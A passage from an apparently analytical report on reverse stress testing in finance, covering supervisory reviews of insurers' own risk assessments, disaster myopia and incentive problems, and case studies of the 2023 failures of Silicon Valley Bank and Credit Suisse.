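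The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission found similar problems in the ordinary stress tests. Some insurers raised their loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by 5% without explaining why they chose that figure. Some tested risks that did not appear in their own risk registers, where firms list their main risks. The Commission took this as a sign that the firms were not using the ORSA in the business. Most reports also lacked adequate evidence that the board had challenged anything, and only a few compared last year's forecasts with what had happened, although this is one of the easiest ways to check whether forecasts are reliable.

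The Isle of Man FSA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) covers 93 non-life insurers, all of which the supervisor classes as low-impact. They answered a questionnaire, and the supervisor selected ten for a closer review of their documents. In their answers:

- 29% said they had not run a reverse stress test.
- 53% looked only one year ahead.
- 48% had not considered what extra resources they might need to meet their own view of their capital needs.
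- None had found that its risks differed materially from the standard formula's assumptions.
- All said that their board had steered the assessment and challenged the results.

The insurers' admissions are probably more reliable than their reassurances, since an insurer has little reason to invent a gap in its own work. It would be surprising if the formula fitted every insurer, and more than half of the 93 had not made the comparison, because the rules don't require it of their class of licence. The unanimous answer about boards also resembles what Swedish insurers said about their own risks before anyone read their reports. A yes on a form is weak evidence that the Isle of Man's boards were active, though they may have been.

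Looking only one year ahead may suit a small insurer that renews every policy annually. It would have been a bad choice for the motor insurer, which after one year had 113% of the capital it thought it needed, but after three years had only 99%. The 29% is also a poor guide to large insurers, which have more staff and face closer supervision.

### Climate scenarios and the UK's feedback

The most encouraging review is EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise* (2025), which covers insurers' use of climate scenarios. Most insurers in the sample now included such scenarios in their ORSAs, which was not the case in 2021, and many quantified the effects. But the progress may not extend to small firms. The sample covered about 85% of the market but only 26% of insurers, so the average insurer in it was about 16 times as large as the average insurer outside it.

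EIOPA also found that countries with similar exposure to climate risk reached different conclusions about whether it was material. This matters because EIOPA expects scenario analysis only from insurers that consider the risk material, so an insurer with a high enough materiality threshold can skip it. Insurers blamed a lack of good data for many of their difficulties and struggled to look beyond the few years that an ORSA normally covers.

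UK supervisors' feedback on the 2022 insurance stress test is less informative about the quality of reverse tests, because the exercise was a forward test for which the PRA set the scenarios. The figures did not explicitly cover liquidity or the wider effects of high inflation, which became pressing that year. The Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, concluded that insurers should also develop their own scenarios. In a summary for clients, PwC (2023) added that the PRA expected boards to become more involved in stress testing.

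### A reviewer's checklist

The same faults recur across these reviews, and a reviewer can check for most of them in an afternoon using the report, the board minutes and the risk register.

1. Could the firm fail earlier than it claims? Ask what its lenders, brokers and largest customers would do while it still had capital left.
2. Has the firm explained the size of each shock? Treat a round number without a reason as a guess.
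3. Does the model react strongly enough? Compare its output with the firm's losses in a past downturn, and check whether government support kept those losses down.
4. Does the scenario hit the firm where it is weakest? Compare it with the largest exposures and with the risk register.
5. Does liquidity suffer when capital does? If not, ask why depositors or policyholders would stay.
6. Would each management action still work if half the market took it? Recalculate the result with a lower sale price and no new capital.
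7. Did the firm work out its own capital needs? Ask for the steps, especially if the answer equals the SCR or a round multiple of it.
8. What did the directors change? Look in the minutes for an objection and for what the staff did about it.

A firm can answer several of these questions by adding a paragraph to next year's report, but a recalculated result is harder to explain away. A reviewer with little time should therefore take the assumption that helps the firm most, make it less favourable, and recalculate to see whether the firm still survives.

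## Why firms dismiss their own failure scenarios

A firm can find a scenario that would destroy it, calculate the damage correctly and still do nothing because its managers decide the scenario is too unlikely to matter. They may sincerely underestimate the danger, or they may recognize it but have little to gain from acting. Better information helps only in the first case, and changing managers' pay helps only in the second.

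### How a danger comes to feel impossible

*Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) gives the best-known account of the misjudgement. It defines disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare and very damaging shocks, and traces it to two mental shortcuts.

The availability heuristic, described by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, is the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Managers remember last year's defaults better than a crisis that ended before they joined the bank, so a crisis feels less likely with every quiet year, even if its true probability hasn't changed. The threshold heuristic, which comes from Herbert Simon's work on attention, is the habit of treating a probability as zero once it seems low enough. Herring, in *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster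 Myopia*, points out that nobody could decide anything without such a rule, because listing the possible disasters would take up all their time. The rule becomes dangerous when memories fade and a real threat starts to seem unlikely enough to ignore.

Guttentag and Herring's main example is large banks' lending to foreign countries in the 1970s. The last wave of defaults by countries had come four decades earlier, and most of the bankers who remembered it had left. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic ones, so foreign lending looked like the safer business. The debt crisis broke out in August 1982, and eight of the ten largest US banks disclosed that their loans to five troubled countries exceeded their equity.

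Competition can make firms more likely to dismiss rare shocks. Suppose a shock that costs a bank 20% of its loans comes once in 50 years on average. A prudent bank would add 0.4 percentage points to its interest rate to cover the risk, and would lose customers to a bank that ignored it. The careless bank has a 67% chance of getting through 20 years unharmed, and by then the prudent one may have closed. Herring says a prudent lender in this position can't charge much more than its competitors, so it can either accept too little compensation for the risk or leave the market.

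Warning signs may also come too late to change anyone's mind. Guttentag and Herring suggest that bankers with large exposures resisted evidence that their earlier decisions were unwise. Many banks made new short-term loans to the troubled countries just before the crisis.

### How careful people can reach the same conclusion

Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can prove their hypothesis, even after a shock. If a bank put the chance of a crisis at 1% a year and the crisis came, the 1% may still have been right. Centuries of records can show how often a river floods, as long as the land and climate stay much the same, but economies change too much between crises for past records to show how often crises occur.

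They also note that a person who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, as Bayesian statisticians recommend, can behave the same way. For example, a director might start out thinking that a shock has a 1 in 20 chance each year, and give this estimate as much weight as 20 years of experience. After n years without a shock, the director's estimate would be 1/(20 + n), which is 1 in 30 after 10 years and 1 in 40 after 20.

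If the board ignores any shock with an estimated chance below 3% a year, it stops considering this one after 14 years without it. But if the true chance was 5% a year, there was a 49% chance of going 14 years without the shock. The director can therefore reason correctly and still leave the bank exposed. To tell this director from a myopic one, a researcher would need to know what both believed at the start, which firms rarely record.

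### Evidence from the 2007–08 crisis

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, looked for disaster myopia in the accounts of 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. For each bank, they divided liquid assets by all liabilities other than short-term funding, and took a higher ratio to mean more risk-taking. They used the generalised method of moments, a statistical method that allows for lasting differences between banks, to test how far a bank's past ratios and conditions such as economic growth explained its current ratio.

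Banks that took more risk in one year tended to take more in the next, with an extra point on the ratio followed by an extra 0.58 to 0.82 of a point in Cornand and Gimet's main regressions. On average the ratio rose until 2007 and then fell. A bank's ratio two years earlier helped to predict its ratio in 2007 but not in 2009, so the past became a poorer guide after the crisis. Cornand and Gimet conclude that the banks suffered from disaster myopia.

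The pattern fits, but the test is weak. The ratio is calculated from a bank's balance sheet, which doesn't show what anyone believed, so a bank that foresaw the crisis and expected a rescue could have produced the same figures. The ratio is also ambiguous because it rises both when a bank relies more on short-term funding, which is risky, and when it swaps loans for liquid assets, which makes it easier to repay depositors.

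What people do with their own money is better evidence of their beliefs. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used the attendance list of a large 2006 industry conference to trace the home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked with securitised mortgages. Between 2004 and 2006 these managers increased their exposure to housing, often by buying second homes or trading up, and their homes performed worse as investments than those of the lawyers and share analysts in the comparison groups. If the managers had known that a crash was coming and kept quiet for the sake of their bonuses, they would presumably have limited their own exposure.

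This is good evidence that many insiders misjudged the market, although Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had hedged in other ways, for example by betting against housing shares. It also doesn't rule out incentives as a cause. A manager who earns a bonus from mortgages has little reason to pay for research that might show the mortgages are dangerous, and so may sincerely not know the risk. Guttentag and Herring expected this, and listed short-term pay, frequent job changes and hopes of government help among the conditions that discourage firms from gathering information.

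Public statements are harder to interpret. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that it was hard to see any reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose even $1 on certain mortgage-related credit default swaps. By early 2009, AIG's gross losses on credit default swaps had passed $60 billion. Cassano may have believed what he said, but an executive on a call with investors also has good reason to sound confident.

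Löffler (2009) argues that standard risk models were not to blame for the surprise at the US housing crash. On this view, either risk managers failed to use their tools, possibly out of myopia, or bank managers overruled them, which sounds more like a problem of power and incentives.

### Why nobody wanted to show management a severe test

The classic account of those incentives is *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech Haldane gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. Some years before the crisis, the Bank and the FSA held seminars with financial firms about their stress tests. The officials found that the firms' routine scenarios were very mild and asked why.

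One banker replied that no individual or team had any incentive to run severe tests and show them to management. In a shock that bad, staff would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. Preparing for it would have meant extra work for very little reward.

This is one unnamed person's remark, which an official retold after events had seemed to confirm it, and the others' silence could have meant several things. But it is consistent with the FSA's suspicion in 2008 that managers were counting on a rescue. Haldane also explains why a government can't easily end that hope. It can promise to let a large bank fail, but when one is about to fail, the damage this would do gives the government a strong reason to break its promise.

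The hope of rescue also gives banks a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, since a government is more likely to help when many banks are in trouble at once. Taking the same risks also protects managers' reputations. Herring quotes Keynes's remark that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined "in a conventional way along with his fellows".

In the speech, Haldane blamed disaster myopia as well as incentives, and showed how calm the decade before the crisis had been. The table gives UK standard deviations in percentage points.

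| | 1998–2007 | Since 1857 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Earnings growth | 0.5 | 6.4 |

UK banks had to simulate a recession of the kind that comes once in 25 years. In the worst of the 25 years to 2007, GDP fell by 1.4%, but the average 1-in-25-year fall over the full record was 3.8%. An analyst using only the decade to 2007 would have called a 3.8% fall impossible, because it was 11 standard deviations from the average. Over the full record, it was only about two away. In 2009 the UK economy shrank by more than 4%.

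The longer record includes two world wars, so it was not obviously the right one to use. The decade to 2007 was also not calm by every measure. Monthly changes in share prices had the same standard deviation as over the previous three centuries, though extreme months were much rarer. An analyst could have defended the short record in good faith or because they wanted a mild result.

Haldane's harshest criticism was that banks used stress tests to manage their regulators instead of their risks. When the Bank of England and the FSA asked banks to test a recession like the one then under way, some replied that it would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year for the capital rules. A test that takes months can't guide decisions in a crisis, even if bad computer systems explain the delay. CEBS (2009), the committee of EU banking supervisors that preceded the EBA, also found that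 many firms' stress tests had too little connection with senior managers' decisions.

### What a reverse stress test changes

A reverse stress test must end in a scenario where the firm fails, but the firm still decides whether that scenario is plausible. The invented bank's board could lower its estimate of the yearly chance of failure from 1.6% to 0.2% by assuming a different correlation between loan losses and interest rates, and the bank's data could not disprove that assumption. A board can adopt the lower figure because it believes it or because it wants to do nothing.

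Firms can estimate the losses from a disaster fairly accurately and still not take it seriously. In August 2005 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime mortgages would lose about 17% if US house prices fell by 5% a year. They called this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a probability of 5%. House prices fell further, and later forecasts put the losses on similar mortgages at about 22%, so the analysts' arithmetic was roughly right. European insurers must now be able to withstand events with a probability of 1 in 200. The analysts gave "meltdown" ten times that probability and still recommended the investment.

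Reverse stress testing might weaken disaster myopia a little. If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, a detailed story of the bank's collapse should make collapse seem more likely. But a team that struggles for weeks to think of a fatal scenario may conclude that the bank is safer than it had thought.

The incentives hardly change. Suppose a risk officer at the invented bank reports that the scenario has a 1.6% chance of happening each year. Halving the duration of the bonds would cut that chance by about 1.5 percentage points and cost £200,000 a year in lost interest. The chief executive's bonus is a tenth of the profits. The losses from failure in the table are assumptions, and the last column is 1.5% of each loss.

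| | Yearly cost of acting (£) | Loss if the bank fails (£) | Yearly benefit of acting (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 180,000 | 8m | 120,000 |
| Chief executive | 20,000 | 1m | 15,000 |
| Depositors, taxpayers and others | 0 | 20m | 300,000 |

Acting is worth more than twice what it costs, but most of the benefit goes to people who are not on the board. The owners and the chief executive would both lose by acting, even though they accept the officer's estimate. If the owners expected a rescue to save half of their £8m, their benefit would drop to £60,000. They also have to pay the cost every year, and nobody can claim credit for a failure that doesn't happen.

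The risk officer is in an even worse position. Suppose the officer would lose £200,000 in pay if the bank failed, and the report has a one-in-four chance of persuading the board. Speaking up is then worth £750 a year to the officer. If it also brings a one-in-ten chance of losing a £20,000 bonus for annoying the chief executive, the expected cost is £2,000, so an officer who cares only about money will describe the scenario as remote.

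Many risk officers care about more than money, and some boards reward candour. But their influence tends to shrink in good times, when the danger seems most remote. Guttentag and Herring observed that when lending is growing and profitable, loan officers gain power and the staff who are supposed to limit the bank's exposure lose it.

The FSA's promise about capital requirements did not change the bonuses. Rules that stop a bank from assuming a rescue in its test are limited in a similar way, because the bank can still count on a rescue when deciding what to do.

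### Which remedies address which problem

Deferred pay, which executives receive years later and can lose if the bank gets into trouble, changes their incentives. If the chief executive stood to lose £2m instead of £1m, the yearly benefit of acting would rise to £30,000, more than the £20,000 it costs. But a chief executive who thinks the bank cannot fail will see no benefit in acting, however much pay is at risk. Executives who expect to receive the money before trouble arrives will also take the threat less seriously. Herring considers the effect of deferred pay and clawbacks (rules that let a firm take pay back) still uncertain.

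People outside the team can help correct the misjudgement by challenging its scenarios. CEBS wanted economists, risk managers and business managers to argue over the scenarios before senior managers saw them, and expected the board to question assumptions such as correlations. This helps if the challengers remember different crises, but less so if they share a bonus pool, so at least one of them should have pay that doesn't depend on this year's profits. They also need to see the scenarios the team rejected, but firms don't have to record those.

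Guttentag and Herring describe a similar approach, "measure and confront", in which supervisors make a bank measure its exposure and present the figure to its directors. Its main advantage is that nobody has to agree on a probability. The invented bank's directors could argue for years about whether a large rise in interest rates is plausible, but they can't dispute that each percentage point of increase costs the bank £2m.

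Haldane proposed publishing stress test results in a standard form, so that investors could demand higher returns from riskier banks. This might help a prudent bank explain why it earns less than its competitors. But investors can be as short-sighted as bankers, and those who expect a rescue have little reason to care about the results. Publication also suits ordinary stress tests better than reverse ones. A bank that had to publish the most plausible way it could fail would be tempted to choose an absurd scenario, and an honest answer could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

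The most direct way to stop a firm from dismissing a scenario is for the authorities to set it. Haldane recommended this, partly because officials "ought to be more immune" to disaster myopia, but he wanted firms to run reverse stress tests as well. Officials don't earn bonuses from loans, so they have less reason to choose a mild scenario. The claim about myopia is weaker, because Haldane says in the same speech that officials are just as likely as bankers to be misled by a long period of calm, and that the tests they required before the crisis relied too much on the preceding decade.

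Supervisors, too, have sometimes been slow to address risks. A jump in interest rates between 1978 and 1981 brought the US savings and loan industry close to insolvency, but according to Guttentag and Herring, its federal supervisor did not begin to develop a way to measure and confront interest rate risk until 1984. Thomas, in *Bankers suffer from 'disaster myopia'; regulators shouldn't ignore it*, makes the same criticism of the supervisors of the US banks that failed in 2023. Even a supervisor who sees the danger may not be able to do much about it because, as Herring notes, it is very hard to restrain a bank with large profits and few visible losses. And if an authority overlooks a danger in a scenario that every bank uses, all the banks may overlook it too.

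From 2000, Spain's central bank made banks set aside reserves in good years based on the losses of the most recent business cycle, however safe anyone thought their loans were at the time. The rule was limited because it relied on a single cycle. Herring thinks it probably reduced the damage in the crisis, but could not have been expected to anticipate losses on that scale. A similar rule for reverse stress tests might require a firm to treat as plausible any shock as large as one in the past century, unless it could explain what had changed.

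## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Nine days later the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS to keep it from failing. Official inquiries have since published much of what managers and supervisors knew at the time, so outsiders can check whether a reverse stress test could have found the scenario that brought down each bank, whether anyone had already found it, and whether knowing about it was enough to prevent it.

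Neither SVB nor Credit Suisse seems to have had a binding duty to run a reverse stress test. The joint US guidance of 2012 covered SVB but only recommended that banks consider the method. Switzerland appears to have had no equivalent of the UK's chapter 15. Credit Suisse did have to write a recovery plan, but a recovery plan sets out how a bank would survive a crisis, not what would cause it to fail.

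Both groups owned British banks, and chapter 15 did apply to those. SVB's British bank had been a separate company only since August 2022, and HSBC bought it for £1 three days after its parent failed. Firms don't publish their reverse stress tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the British subsidiaries foresaw their parents' collapse. Even if they did, they had no control over how their parents did business. The two failures are therefore good for testing the reasoning behind reverse stress tests, but they provide little evidence of whether the British rule works.

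### Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet

Technology start-ups raised large sums from investors in 2021 and deposited much of the money at SVB, whose assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure, describes how SVB invested a large part of these deposits in mortgage bonds issued by the US government or its agencies. The bonds carried little risk of default, but most had ten years or more to run. By the end of 2022, SVB's held-to-maturity bonds had a duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 6%.

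| End of 2022 | SVB | Average of similar US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Held-to-maturity bonds as a share of securities | 78% | 42% |
| Uninsured deposits as a share of all deposits | 94% | 41% |
| CET1 ratio | 12% | 10% |

SVB looked better capitalised than its peers, but it carried its held-to-maturity bonds at cost, so its CET1 ratio did not reflect the fall in their price. MUFG's *A closer look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a policy note by the Japanese bank's American arm, puts that loss at more than $15bn at the end of 2022. SVB's tangible common equity, which excludes intangible assets such as goodwill, was only $11.8bn.

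On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21bn of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8bn and wanted to raise $2.25bn of new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100bn more on 10 March. Together, these actual and expected withdrawals were roughly 85% of SVB's deposits, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19bn of deposits over 16 days in 2008.

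### A reverse test from public figures

By late February 2023, SVB had published enough for an outsider to run a rough reverse stress test, including its assets of $212bn and deposits of about $173bn. The result depends heavily on the failure point chosen.

| Failure point | What could cause it | Size needed at end-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gone, with bonds at cost | Loan losses | 16% of all loans |
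| Capital gone, with bonds at market prices | Rise in interest rates | None, because the loss already exceeded capital |
| Cash and other bonds used up | Withdrawals | 27% of deposits |

An analyst who valued SVB's bonds at cost would have worried only about its loans and concluded that the bank was very safe. At market prices, the pre-tax loss on the bonds was larger than the bank's capital. Tax relief might have covered a quarter of that loss, but this would have left barely $0.5bn of capital against $212bn of assets.

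The third row is based on the assumption that SVB could pay depositors from its cash and from the bonds its accounts already showed at market prices. It had about $26bn of these bonds and at most $21bn of cash, since loans and securities made up 90% of its assets. Once depositors had withdrawn that $47bn, the bank would have had to borrow against its held-to-maturity bonds or sell some of them. Selling would generally have required it to revalue the whole portfolio and show the $15bn loss in its accounts.

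In the analyst's completed scenario, companies with far more than the insured $250,000 in their accounts notice the loss, depositors withdraw a little over a quarter of the money, and selling bonds to cover the withdrawals wipes out the bank's capital. This is close to what happened, although SVB didn't get as far as selling those bonds.

Some of that closeness comes from hindsight. Washington Mutual had lost only about a tenth of its deposits in its final run, so an analyst who relied on past runs could have called 27% far-fetched. The analyst also couldn't see how much SVB could borrow. The held-to-maturity bonds were still worth about $76bn and made good collateral. If SVB could have borrowed that much at once, it would have survived withdrawals of $123bn, or 71% of deposits.

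SVB could actually borrow much less. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that SVB had pledged little collateral to the central bank's emergency lending facility, had not run test transactions with it, and could not move its bonds there quickly. Only an insider could have included these limits in the test. They probably didn't decide the outcome, because even $123bn would have been less than the withdrawals SVB expected by the end of 10 March.

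A test at the start of 2022 would have been more useful, because the bank still had time to protect itself, but its result would have been less alarming. Mortgage bonds last longer when rates rise, because fewer homeowners refinance, so their duration was shorter at the start of 2022. If it was four years, each percentage-point rise in rates would have cost SVB about $3.6bn, and wiping out its capital would have taken a rise of 3.2 points. Five-year US government yields had not risen that much within a year since the 1980s. They rose by less than that in 2022 too, but the bonds' lengthening duration made up the difference. A director could have dismissed the scenario in good faith, especially if relying on a simple model that held duration fixed.

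### What the bank already knew

SVB measured how far a rise in interest rates would reduce its economic value, meaning the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. It had breached its limits on this measure on and off since 2017. A board committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. In 2022, SVB responded to several warnings from its models by changing the models' assumptions.

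| 2022 | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March to July | Managers feared that falling rates would reduce income | Removed the hedges against rising rates |
| April | Rate risk above the bank's limit | Assumed that deposits would stay longer |
| From July | Repeated failures of its internal liquidity test | Planned to arrange more borrowing |
| October | Continuing liquidity shortfall | Adopted less conservative test assumptions |

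The liquidity test measured whether SVB had enough liquid assets to cover the withdrawals and other payments it might face in a crisis. At the end of August, the bank was about $18bn short over 30 days, and a month later it was about $23bn short over 90 days. The October changes cut the 30-day requirement by about $13bn, which would have reduced the August shortfall to about $5bn without adding any cash.

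SVB's assumption that a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would come after the first 30 days mattered even more. The Federal Reserve's supervisors were still reviewing this assumption when the bank failed. In the worst case they considered, another $27bn would leave within 30 days, which would have raised the August shortfall to $45bn under the original assumptions. Because the results varied so much, a manager who wanted a smaller shortfall could probably find an assumption that produced one.

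It isn't clear why the managers loosened the test. The Federal Reserve could not establish what they intended by the October changes, and some of the assumptions they replaced may have been too harsh. But all the changes to the models made the bank look safer, and they came when it was over its limits. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits and shareholder returns, and was not tied to any measure of risk. Disaster myopia may also have contributed, since the managers seem to have worried more about falling rates than rising ones.

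SVB's full board could have learned a great deal from a reverse stress test, because it would have combined the bond losses and the withdrawals in a single scenario, though the treasury staff would have learned little about each weakness on its own. The directors first received a substantial account of the deposit problem in November 2022, when the hedges were gone and the bonds had already lost most of the value they would lose.

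SVB's remedies also became riskier with time. At the start of 2022 it could have kept its hedges and given up some profit. That autumn it could still have tried to raise capital before depositors were frightened, though probably at a poor price. When it did try, in March 2023, the announcement set off the run.

### What the Federal Reserve knew

The Federal Reserve's staff also had most of the relevant information. In June 2022 they listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to CET1 capital, including SVB, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. On 14 February 2023 they used SVB as an example when they briefed the governors on rising rates, and warned that banks with large unrealised losses faced "significant safety and soundness risks".

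In Senate testimony, Kupiec (2023) called it shocking that examiners had failed to appreciate the effect of rising rates, since SVB reported the market value of its bonds every quarter. The June list shows that some staff had appreciated it. But the examiners who dealt with SVB rated its liquidity satisfactory in August 2022, partly because it owned so many of these bonds, and postponed a full examination of its interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

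None of the internal surveillance reports considered a very fast run. A reverse stress test could have brought one up, because whoever writes one has to explain how the bank would fail, and bond losses alone don't make a bank fail if its depositors stay.

The test is less likely to have made supervisors act in time. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement. According to the review, supervisors were slow because they worked in a culture of consensus in which staff kept collecting evidence. Staff in such a culture would give little weight to a hypothetical collapse, especially at a bank that was still making money.

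### Official scenarios and Barr's proposal

The official stress tests would not have helped. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that SVB had never undergone one, because it had only recently grown large enough and banks of its size were tested every two years. The harshest scenario for 2022 also assumed that interest rates on US government debt would fall, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

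The Federal Reserve's policy led almost automatically to falling rates in its harshest scenario. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, a speech he gave as the central bank's vice chair for supervision, explained that this scenario had to include unemployment of at least 10% and steep falls in house prices. Past recessions of this kind came with low inflation and lower rates. The Federal Reserve later added an exploratory market shock with more inflation, and the banks it tested generally lost less than under the main shock. But the exploratory shock covered trading and counterparty losses and excluded unrealised losses from interest rate risk, so it would not have revealed SVB's problem either.

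The liquidity coverage ratio, a common liquidity requirement, would probably not have given warning either. SVB was exempt from it, but the Federal Reserve has calculated that the bank would have had about 102% or 103% on a reduced version of the ratio between March 2022 and February 2023, just above the minimum. *Don't rush to undo the tailoring of bank liquidity requirements*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites its author's own estimate that SVB would have needed 200% to withstand its outflows.

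In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve suggested, but did not adopt as policy, that supervisors could use "pre-mortem" exercises or reverse stress tests to consider how an individual bank might get into acute distress. That summer, Barr said supervisors should look at a bank and ask "what would it take to break this institution?", according to Fox Business' *Fed exploring ways to speed up bank oversight, strengthen stress tests*. He described the central bank's thinking on this as "pretty nascent".

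Under the British rule, by contrast, the firm runs the test. Supervisors have less reason than the bank to prefer a comfortable answer, but they know less about details such as which bonds it can pledge by the next morning. They could reasonably write the first draft and require the bank to correct it. In his October speech, Barr argued for several exploratory scenarios that would not affect capital requirements, but he did not mention reverse stress tests.

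### Which other US banks the test would have flagged

A test that picks out SVB is useful only if it doesn't also pick out most other banks. A first check is to apply it to the average peer in the Federal Reserve's comparison. The table assumes that the peer's held-to-maturity bonds had lost the same share of their value as SVB's, that its liabilities were 90% of its assets, and that all its assets other than loans and securities were cash.

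| Share of total assets, end-2022 | SVB | Average peer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-to-maturity bonds | 7% | 2% |
| Cash and other bonds | 22% | 32% |
| Uninsured deposits | 77% | 30% |

The average peer could have repaid all of its uninsured depositors without using its held-to-maturity bonds, whereas SVB could have repaid less than 30% of its uninsured deposits. The difference is so large that moderate errors in the assumptions wouldn't change the conclusion.

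However, many banks can be weak even when the average is sound. Several smaller banks ranked above SVB on the June 2022 list, but only a handful of US banks failed in 2023, so a test based only on bond losses would have flagged many banks that survived. Some of them might have failed too without government intervention. After SVB failed, the authorities protected all of its depositors and offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds, which probably stopped other runs.

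The test would also have missed some vulnerable banks. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, relied heavily on uninsured deposits but had much smaller bond losses relative to its capital. An analyst would have caught it only by taking seriously the possibility of a run that didn't start with a large hidden loss. First Republic, which failed in May, had lost value mostly on low-rate mortgages, so an analyst would have caught it only by revaluing its loans as well as its bonds.

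Investors had the same public figures and mostly saw no emergency. On 1 March 2023, 12 share analysts rated SVB a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell", and its credit ratings had been stable for years. Bets against its shares had been rising since April 2022, so some people had probably done similar arithmetic. But if the danger had been as obvious as it looks in the table, the share price would presumably have fallen much further before 8 March.

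### Credit Suisse's comfortable ratios

Years of scandals and losses had made clients doubt Credit Suisse, although it had no losses in its bond portfolio comparable to SVB's. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) puts the bank's cumulative loss for 2012 to 2022 at CHF 32.3bn. Over roughly the same period, the bank paid CHF 31.7bn in bonuses and other variable pay.

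Credit Suisse's regulatory ratios nevertheless looked healthy, according to figures from the Swiss supervisor FINMA in *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). The group's CET1 ratio was 13.5% in mid-2022, and its liquidity coverage ratio averaged 192% in the third quarter. The latter was slightly above the median bank's at the start of the ECB's 2026 exercise. The group held CHF 227bn of liquid assets against about CHF 370bn of client deposits, enough on paper to repay 61% of them.

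On 1 October 2022, a rumour spread on social media that a large international investment bank was about to collapse. Credit Suisse's clients withdrew about CHF 92bn that month and CHF 138bn over the quarter, or 37% of all deposits. The October total was almost exactly what the liquidity coverage ratio's standard assumptions implied, but wealthy clients with large deposits left much faster than assumed. Withdrawals also continued beyond the 30 days that the ratio covers.

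Withdrawals from Credit Suisse eased in January and February 2023. In March, SVB failed, Credit Suisse admitted to weaknesses in its financial controls, and its largest shareholder ruled out investing more. Clients withdrew CHF 13.2bn from Credit Suisse on 15 March, CHF 17.1bn the next day and CHF 10.1bn the day after. Without a second round of emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank, the bank would have become insolvent by midday on 17 March.

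Withdrawals in the fourth quarter and that final week totalled about CHF 183bn, well below the CHF 227bn of liquid assets the bank had started with. The comparison is rough, because Credit Suisse also lost other funding and raised some new money. But much of the gap arose because the parent bank needed cash in the right currencies to settle payments and couldn't freely use liquid assets held elsewhere in the group. Other financial firms also began to demand collateral or payment in advance. An analyst who used the group's total liquid assets to set the failure point would have overestimated the withdrawals the bank could survive.

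FINMA had let Credit Suisse's parent bank value its subsidiaries more highly than new accounting rules would have allowed. A Swiss parliamentary committee found that without this "regulatory filter", the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. FINMA doesn't think the parent's weak capital caused the loss of confidence, but says it limited how the bank could respond. A reverse stress test of the parent without the filter would have shown that it had already passed a regulatory failure point.

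In the summer of 2022, Credit Suisse could have described the scenario that led to its failure if it had defined failure as the loss of market confidence. The scenario needed only another quarterly loss, a downgrade and a rumour, and the bank had already had a quarterly loss and a downgrade that year. Almost any bank would fail if it lost more than a third of its deposits, but such a run was more likely at Credit Suisse than at its competitors. By June 2022 it had to pay 9.75% on a new bond that counted towards its capital, much more than comparable banks, and the cost of insuring its debt against default was also unusually high. A supervisor who ran the same reverse stress test on every large bank would have needed such market evidence to decide which bank to worry about first.

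### What Credit Suisse's plans assumed

FINMA last approved Credit Suisse's group recovery plan in 2022, while asking for improvements. The plan relied on actions such as selling businesses, cutting costs and raising capital, but it described their effects only for the group as a whole, so it didn't show whether they would help the parent bank. When Credit Suisse tried to carry out the plan, the sale prices it could get were far below those it had assumed, and it couldn't find buyers quickly for some businesses.

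Managers refused other actions because they conflicted with the bank's strategy. They didn't want to sell parts of the wealth management business or float the Swiss bank on the stock market, and they argued that deeper cuts would reduce future profits and create bad publicity. Future profits were a poor reason to keep a business the bank could still sell when it might not survive the winter, though these objections would have been reasonable if it had had time to recover.

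Credit Suisse's liquidity plan had the same kind of flaw. The bank had prepared assets to borrow up to about CHF 50bn from the central bank and tested the procedure every year. In December 2022 it came close to using the facility several times, but held back because it feared clients would take this as a sign of distress. SVB, by contrast, had failed to prepare its emergency borrowing. A reverse stress test should therefore assess whether managers would be willing to take each action, as well as whether they could.

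The bank also took several weeks to estimate how a downgrade would affect its liquidity, and it regularly underestimated withdrawals and overestimated how much its own measures would raise. Even a well-chosen scenario is of little use in a crisis if the bank needs weeks to calculate its effects.

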